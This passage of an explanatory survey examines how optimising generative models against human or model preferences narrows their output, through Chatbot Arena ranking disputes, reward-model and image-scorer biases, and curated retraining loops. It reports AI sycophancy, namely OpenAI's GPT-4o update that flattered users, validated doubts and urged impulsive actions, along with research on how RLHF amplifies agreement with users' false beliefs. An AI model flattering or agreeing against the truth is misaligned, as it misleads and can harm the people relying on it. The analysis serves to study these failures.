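*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* repeated the CIFAR-10 set-up with rewards for different classes. The researchers measured the variety of classes by entropy, which can be converted into the number of equally common classes that would give the same value. A single preference left the equivalent of 1.03 classes. Two equally frequent preferences left 3.0, and five left 5.4 out of the original ten. But when one preference governed 30% of choices and the other 70%, only 1.04 remained, and the minority's favourite had almost vanished. Too little separation between the rewards or too few candidates could explain this, and the result suggests that multiple preferences give variety only fragile protection when the groups are unequal.

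Image quality also improved with more preferences, according to a measure that compares generated images with real ones. But that measure penalises missing classes, so the improvement partly reflects the same gain in variety.

Falahati and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two preferred answer lengths. Its answers stayed more varied in length the further apart those two lengths were. In a simulation with points on a plane, the generator kept two clusters when the two preferences were far apart and moved to the region between them when they were close.

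*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that when an adversary selects part of the data against users' preferences, the average reward may rise and fall without reaching its maximum.

### When the developer selects before the public

In practice, a developer first selects what a model learns, and the public then chooses among the released model's outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which an owner's picks train the next model, and the public's picks from that model join the data for later rounds.

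They describe three outcomes. If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the model narrows to those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If the owner and the public share none, the model produces only the owner's favourites, and the public's choices determine which of those remain.

The owner gains priority in this model because the owner's picks train the next generator directly, while the public's picks only enter a growing collection from which the owner selects again. If both sets of picks changed the model by the multiplication rule, their order would not matter. With many candidates, the two multipliers would combine into exp(owner's reward + public's reward) whichever came first, so the loop would favour outputs with the highest total reward.

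The experimental support for the owner's priority is uncertain. In a test with GPT-2, the two sides preferred different answer lengths, and the average length settled at around four words. This fits the theorem only if the owner preferred three to four words, the range given in the caption to the results, but the paper's description of the set-up gives the range as one to three.

The paper also contains an impossibility theorem. When the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously keep both sides' favourites, treat the two sides alike, and reach the same result from any starting model. Choosing between the sides at random with equal probability can satisfy the first two conditions, but the proportions among each side's favourites still depend on the starting model.

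In the goblin case, OpenAI was in a position similar to the owner's. It chose the Nerdy reward, and users saw the results afterwards. Their complaints helped change ChatGPT, but only because the company investigated them and altered the training. The two-party model doesn't include such a step because its owner's preferences never change.

### How far the theorem fits the goblins

Under the theorem, a barely noticeable preference can produce a visible habit. If answers with goblins were rare and had a reward only 0.1 above the average, ten rounds of selection would make them about 2.7 times as common, close to the 175% increase that OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1. The reward difference and the number of rounds are illustrative, because OpenAI has published neither.

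The theory also helps to explain why OpenAI filtered its data as well as removing the reward. In the theory, if every output has the same reward, each new generator produces each kind of output in the same proportion as the one before. Removing a reward therefore stops a habit from growing but does not reverse it. To make goblins rarer, a developer has to remove them from the selected outputs or add data that contain fewer of them. GPT-5.5 is not a clean test of this, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still active during its training.

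ChatGPT did not come close to the theorem's limit, where every answer would contain a goblin. Only a few model generations separated GPT-5.1 from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI intervened before the habit could grow further. Language models also normally learn from large amounts of human writing, which would have held the habit back, as in the table for mixed data.

The first increase in creature words probably did not require a retraining loop, because in OpenAI's account reinforcement learning made them more frequent before anyone reused the outputs for fine-tuning. The two processes are mathematically similar, but OpenAI has not measured how much each contributed. To find out, it could train one model on the reused answers and another on the same answers with the creature words removed, then compare how often each mentions goblins.

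The theorem can describe how a habit grows where a scorer rewards it, but it doesn't cover the spread of goblins to answers without the Nerdy instructions. In the theory, an output's probability changes only because of its own reward, apart from rescaling, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy answers would leave all other answers unchanged. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the answers, so training on one kind of prompt can change the response to another. Explaining the spread therefore requires a theory of how neural networks generalise.

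## Human votes as the target: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update

A company can use people's votes to choose between finished models, or use users' ratings as a reward when training a model. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, with a version of its model that people could not download. Later that month, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT three days after completing its release, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

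### How votes become a ranking

The ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The models' names appear after the vote. Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving one score to each language model instead of one to each answer. It can therefore compare two language models that have never been paired in a vote, using their results against shared opponents. The scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a model with a 100-point lead over another is predicted to win 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead is predicted to win 51%.

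An Arena score requires at least 1,000 votes, too many for a company to collect after every training step. But a company can enter several unreleased variants under codenames, learn privately how each did and release the voters' favourite. It can also train on the conversations Arena shares from these tests. Some prompts are predictable too, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025 (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025).

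### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's April 2025 entry in Chatbot Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the Maverick model it released to the public. Meta acknowledged that the entry was an experimental chat version, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Another press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, repeats the description "optimized for conversationality".

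After users complained, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

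Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality people noticed to services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 installations. This may explain some complaints about the released model, but it doesn't explain why Meta entered a different model in Chatbot Arena.

The 30-place gap may overstate the difference between the models. The Decoder notes that scores often differ only marginally, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. The ranks also don't show which of Meta's changes won the votes. Arena could estimate part of the answer with a method called style control, which moved the experimental model from second place to fifth.

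### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started Arena, introduced the method by adding terms for style to the vote model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s is a model's score, and each z measures how much more of one style feature A's answer has than B's. The features are length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths, then rescaled. An extra 20 tokens therefore raises z much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Fitting the formula to the votes gives a weight γ for each feature, along with scores that estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

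| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets 56% of the votes when the models are otherwise equal, an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. The apparent effect of lists shrinks by nearly three-quarters once the formula includes length, so lists seem to have won votes mainly because longer answers contain more of them.

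In the overall ranking of August 2024, style control lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

The method can overcorrect for length. Each model has its own score in the formula, so the weight on length comes from contests in which a model wrote more or less than it usually does against the same opponent. If models write more when they have more to explain, those longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The weight on length then includes some of the value of the explanation, and the correction lowers the scores of models that explain well.

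It can also remove too little, because any feature missing from the formula still counts towards the model's score. The first version ignored emojis and tone, but Arena later added both, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Models with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This result is also observational, so part of the advantage may come from better answers that happened to be cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

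Arena said that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Convergence on what voters like would produce this pattern, but Arena did not measure the trend. Claude 3.7's rise after the correction also suggests that at least one leading company had not followed it.

Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a company that trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach its chatbot to write at length.

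### Picking the best of many private variants

Singh and colleagues analysed data on 2 million contests between 243 models. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Adding Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43.

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is doing best-of-n selection with whole models. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage, but their paper gives two sizes for it, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

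Much of this dispute depends on whether the variants differ. Let s be the standard deviation of their true scores and e the standard deviation of the random error in a measured score. If the true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the best measured score among 27 variants is on average about 2.0 × √(s² + e²) above the variants' true average. A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real.

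With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, the standard error e of a variant's score is about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would then appear 13 points better than it is, and fresh votes would remove the whole lead. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would lead the average by about 42 points. About 38 of those points would remain however many people voted.

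LMArena regards the lasting part as legitimate because a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. Voters do like the winning variant most, but they may like it for its length or cheerfulness. Collecting fresh votes corrects for luck, but the ranking is still subject to Goodhart's law.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. This is correct, but it means that chance alone can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and their margins of error also overlapped.

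Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, but LMArena points to rules it published in March 2024. Under those rules, developers could have unreleased models tested anonymously and would receive a private result and up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). However, LMArena also promised in its reply to state explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants, so some developers may not have known that they could.

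Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as their paper acknowledges. LMArena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

### Training on Arena's data

Companies whose models appear more often also collect more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. A model from either company took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

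LMArena also disputes the share of open models, putting it at 40.9%, while the researchers reported about 9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The researchers count models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, separately, at another 29.7%. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To test how much the data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared the copies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

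LMArena objects that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's ranking and Arena's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model tuned on Arena data would gain as much with human voters as with GPT-4o as the judge. The flat MMLU scores also don't settle whether the gain was superficial, because a model can become much more useful in conversation without learning new facts.

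Arena's treatment of old models can also distort the ranking. According to Singh and colleagues, it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed 47 as retired. A retired model's score is based on the prompts users sent while it was active, and the mix of prompts changes over time. The share in English, for example, fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

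### The rules in 2026

Arena still allows companies to test several variants privately. Its rules of April 30, 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, set no fixed limit on the number of variants and do not require companies to publish every result. Singh and colleagues had recommended both a limit, such as three variants at a time, and the publication of all results.

Other rules address the problems of 2025 more directly. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the advantage of a lucky result in pre-release testing. Only models available to the public can stay on the leaderboard. A company may have a new model listed up to two weeks before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.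 Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

These rules would exclude an entry like the experimental Maverick unless Meta also released that version. They don't discourage a company from tuning its released model to appeal to Arena's voters.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to flatter and agree is usually called sycophancy.

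OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agreeable answer is 0.4 points worse overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points better, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

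OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update.

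The A/B tests measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. They were unlikely to reveal a fault in the thumbs signal, because users who enjoy flattery will reward it in both training and testing. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their doubts were better evidence about the signal than another favourable user metric would have been.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

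In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how someone feels about an answer before they have acted on its advice. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure and to trace to a particular answer.

The causal explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says the update's other changes, including memory changes and fresher data, may have contributed. As in the goblin case, OpenAI reports no comparison run without the suspected reward.

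### When preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, and let β be the size of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for its inverse.) Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the others. Then

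change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/(pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and each scores 0.1 higher than a correction would. The share of agreeing answers rises to 40% at β = 0.1 and to 65% at β = 0.05. If the reference model almost never agrees, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate training changes little.

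When the penalty is large, comparing average scores is enough to predict which kind of answer will become more common. With a smaller penalty, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose that all corrections score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1 and one in ten scores 0.4. Agreeing answers have the lower average, −0.05, and with a penalty of β = 1 their share falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. At β = 0.1 their share rises to 59%, and nearly all of those answers are the kind that scores 0.4. A developer who checks only average scores could miss this increase.

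The scores come from people's choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring them to corrections is positive. A majority preference for agreement is not enough. If people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose agreement in 54% of cases overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09 because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

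Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe any mistake it contains. Arena's voters and ChatGPT's users both judge answers to their own prompts, whereas a paid annotator may judge answers to prompts someone else wrote.

They did test how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and either added a user's hint towards a wrong answer or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on about 30% to 40%.

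Best-of-n selection then made answers more sycophantic on the prompts where the average score favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Choosing the highest scores would be expected to have this effect, but the researchers had measured the averages on a different model's answers, so the result also shows that the tilt carried over from one model's answers to another's.

To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting β × log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing answer whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. This returns agreement to the reference model's level and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

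### Which features reward models overvalue

To find out whether a reward model overvalues a feature, researchers have to change that feature alone and compare the model's choices with people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result without it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language-model judges.

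Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of pairs and chose the more technical or vaguer answer much more often than people did. They also chose answers with lists much of the time, but this mostly matched people's choices, with disagreement of around 15%.

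People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate, but the language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A company that replaces human annotators with such judges could therefore make flattery worse. Chatbot users in general may choose flattery more often than the annotators did, because the annotators were reading flattery addressed to someone else.

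All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The reward models strongly preferred jargon even though the imbalance in the data was small, as one would expect if they used jargon as a proxy for quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on new pairs of answers in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and fine-tuning widened the gap. The study counts this as an error because it takes the majority's choice as correct, but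 after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would probably have wanted a reward model that favored flattery less than its users did.

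## Image generators trained to please aesthetic scorers

Many developers train text-to-image generators on the scores of preference models, much as they train chatbots. Researchers can often see these scorers' biases easily by asking a generator for a blurred photograph or an angry face and looking at the result.

### How image scorers learn and where developers use them

Most image scorers start as a model that judges how well a picture matches a caption, such as CLIP or BLIP. Developers then train that model further on people's choices. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of three widely used scorers collected those choices, and *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists the amounts of data.

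| Scorer | Source of the choices | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users of a web app typed prompts and clicked the picture they preferred | Over 500,000 image samples |
| ImageReward | Annotators rated pictures for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them | 137,000 preferences |
| HPSv2 | Annotators ranked pictures by quality and match to the prompt, with quality taking precedence | 798,000 preferences |

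HPS stands for Human Preference Score. Its third version, HPSv3, learned from 1.5 million pairs, including some with real photographs.

Developers use these scorers to filter training pictures, train generators and rank the finished generators. Some also use them during generation, to pick the best of several candidates or to steer a single picture.

A scorer's preferences can therefore affect the same generator more than once. Suppose half the available pictures are bright, and a scorer that favours brightness doubles the odds of a bright picture at each stage. Filtering raises the share of bright pictures to 67%, training raises it to 80%, and picking among the finished pictures raises it to 89%. If the developer then ranks generators with the same scorer, the shift counts as an improvement.

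### Asking for unattractive pictures

Artists sometimes want a picture to be dark, blurred or ugly. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators follow such requests. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and, for each one, chose two to four visual qualities from a list of twelve that included lighting, colour and detail. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for the bad version of those qualities. Ten generators then made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one.

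DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1 and on a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, did especially badly. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than the picture it had made without it. A language model whose ratings agreed closely with people's judged the fit.

Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score both pictures against the original caption. HPSv3 gives higher scores to conventionally beautiful pictures, so a large drop in score means that the generator made a less conventional picture when prompted to.

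| Generator | Preference training | Fall in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some for looks | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and match to the prompt | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | Its own team's taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next row | 5.2 |
| The same, trained further | PickScore | 2.8 |
| SDXL | Starting point for the next row | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 4.2 |
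| Nano Banana | Not public | 9.4 |

Training on a scorer reduced the fall in score by about two-thirds in Flux and nearly half in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Playground's score fell slightly further than SDXL's, but its ordinary pictures had higher scores to begin with. The judge found that Playground followed the rewritten prompts less often, but found no clear drop for the version trained on PickScore.

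A generator can score well and still change its style on request. Google's Nano Banana scored about 12.1 on ordinary pictures, nearly the same as Flux Dev, but changed its style far more when the prompt asked for it. Flux Krea also changed more than Flux Dev, but its team's narrower taste may not explain the difference, because Krea started from a version of Flux without preference training.

The researchers then gave each scorer both pictures and the rewritten prompt, and counted how often it chose the picture that fit the prompt. Random guessing would be right half the time.

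| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from CLIP, and ImageReward from BLIP, so the models could recognise these styles before they were trained on people's choices. One weakness of the test is that a scorer that simply gave ugly pictures higher scores would also have done well. The unattractive picture was apparently the right answer in nearly every pair, judging by the other accuracy measures reported for most scorers.

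PickScore usually gave the right picture the higher score, but training on it still made Stable Diffusion 3.5 more conventional. This may be because few training prompts ask for ugly images. If the scorer rewards polish on all the other prompts, the generator may learn to polish everything, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

HPSv3 did worst, although it is the newest of these scorers and learned from the most data. Guo and colleagues point to how its developers chose that data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and only pairs with over 95% confidence among annotators went into training. This filtering removes careless answers, but also the pictures on which people's tastes differ. HPSv3 also uses a different underlying model from its predecessors, so the filtering may not fully explain the result.

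### Angry faces, blurred photographs and paintings

The same study tested whether scorers penalise negative emotions. The researchers generated happy faces, then edited each one to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 chose the angry one over the happy one only 19% of the time. It did somewhat better with fear (32%) and sadness (44%). ImageReward chose the angry face 55% of the time, and BLIP did so 96% of the time.

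Only the happy faces were unedited, so HPSv3 may have penalised traces of editing as well as the emotion. But DanceFlux was similarly biased towards happy faces when it generated faces from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 1, its faces scored 0.61 for happiness when it was prompted for happy faces, but only 0.27 for anger when it was prompted for angry ones. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both.

Guo and colleagues tested scorers on 2,928 real photographs, collected from photography sites, that had deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each photograph, they had a generator make a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. They then scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated damaged or ageing film,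 the gap was 13.2 points.

The clean pictures also differed from the photographs in composition and resolution, which could account for part of the gap. But they lacked the one thing the prompt specifically requested, and a scorer that gave much weight to the prompt should have penalized them for that.

About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would place them tenth of twelve on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators, though the comparison is loose because the paintings and the generated pictures had different prompts. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while generated pictures made to look attractive typically score between 10 and 15. The low scores don't mean that the paintings were unrecognisable, because BLIP gave the paintings and their captions an average match of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

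A low score does no harm to *The Scream*. A generator trained on that score, however, has a reason to avoid pictures like it.

### How optimisation changes the people in pictures

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's race or gender, so improving the picture should not change either. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, which adjusts one picture at a time. The image generator turns random noise into a picture, and ReNO repeatedly changes that noise to raise the picture's score, without changing the generator.

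The researchers first searched for noise from which the neutral prompt would produce, for example, an Asian female doctor. They then optimised the picture and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed, using three generators and several scorers. On average, optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of the non-White people into people classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who already looked White almost always stayed that way. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

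Some of this could have happened with any scorer. The generators rarely produce these groups from a neutral prompt, so the researchers had to search for suitable noise, and any adjustment might move a picture back towards the generator's usual output. But that would not explain why HPS had a much larger effect than CLIP, or why non-White people mostly kept their apparent race when the researchers reversed the process to lower the score. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classifier was based on CLIP and may have mistaken changes in lighting or style for changes in race.

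The scorers showed the same preferences when no image generator was being optimised. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt included negative words such as "dishonest". For prompts about jobs, the scorers tended to favour women's faces in occupations with more women in the United States, and men's faces in those with more men.

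The shift towards White faces is convergence in the strict sense, because three different generators moved towards the same kind of person. Optimising for PickScore also raised the share of pictures classified as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, when the prompts described everyday scenes and named the person's race and gender.

### A preference for attractive faces, from raters to generators

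Most studies of scorers can't show whether a bias came from the people whose choices the scorers learned from. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) began by testing human raters. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference. They told participants that the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. The participants then rated each face's attractiveness.

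The analysis compared only the two real photographs, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. People tended to rank the photograph with the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions mentioned quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic preference instructions (p = 0.028). Some of the association may reflect real quality, because real photographs can still differ in focus and lighting, and good lighting can improve both the picture and the attractiveness of the face.

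Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate a vote-based leaderboard. When the generated faces were much more attractive than the real ones (67.9 against 34.1 out of 100), the generated faces led by 124 points, enough to win about 67% of votes. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), the real faces led by 12. If the lead changes in proportion to the gap in attractiveness, each point of attractiveness adds about 3 leaderboard points, and generated faces would lead equally attractive real ones by only about 19.

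To test the scorers, the researchers edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 features at a time by varying amounts. One feature was "attractive", as labelled in the dataset behind the editing tool. The size of this edit correlated with the score at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.30 for ImageReward. No other feature correlated more strongly with the first three scorers' ratings. CLIP did not show the same pattern, so the pattern probably came from the preference data. On real photographs, where editing errors can't be the cause, HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness at 0.35.

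ImageReward's weaker bias fits the difference between the two sets of instructions in the rater study. ImageReward's annotators were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match to the prompt, while PickScore's users were told to click the picture they personally preferred. But the scorers also differ in their underlying models and training pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

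Finally, the preference for attractive faces passed from scorers to generators. The researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the image's HPSv2.1 score. A separate model rated the faces' average attractiveness at 0.15 out of 1 before optimisation and 0.87 after it. SDXL-Turbo's faces rose from 0.49 to 0.69. In both cases, the scorer's general preference for attractive faces outweighed its check that the image matched the prompt.

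Training two generators on HPSv2.1 and PickScore also made the faces they produced more attractive, younger and more often female. In pictures of people at work, however, optimizing for ImageReward turned many women into men. The direction of a gender bias therefore depends on the scorer and the kind of picture, and a correction for one combination could be wrong for another.

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the score itself. Their method adds a multiple of the face's predicted attractiveness and a constant:

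corrected score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

They choose the two numbers to make the corrected score as independent of attractiveness as possible without changing it more than necessary. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on pictures not used to fit the numbers. Like Arena's style control, the method can overcorrect. If a generator draws attractive faces more accurately, the correction removes some real quality from the score. The researchers intend it only for prompts that don't mention attractiveness.

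### When scorers disagree about looks

Several scorers favour attractive faces, but their preferences differ in other ways. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 tends to favour bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore tends to favour dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. The researchers judged this from example pictures and did not measure brightness or colour directly.

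The examples come from inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. Shen and colleagues trained two such generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, using each scorer in turn to choose the best and worst of 16 candidates for every training example. They also tried an ensemble that averaged the rankings of nine scorers. GPT-4 then rated the results on test pictures.

| Scorer used in training | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
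|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

PickScore helped BrushNet most, while HPSv2 helped FLUX.1 Fill slightly more. Shen and colleagues argue that HPSv2 pushed colour and detail too far in BrushNet's pictures, which were already vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures benefited from the same push. This explanation fits the examples, but the differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small. Training it on randomly chosen preferences changed its rating by 0.4 points, about half the gain from HPSv2.

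Two developers who use the same scorer may shift their generators in the same direction and still produce different-looking pictures. If they use scorers with opposite preferences, their generators may become less alike. The ensemble avoided both extremes of colour and did nearly as well as the better scorer for each generator. But it would still rate attractive faces higher, as most scorers do, and if every developer adopted it, they would all have the same target again.

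### Keeping the generator's variety

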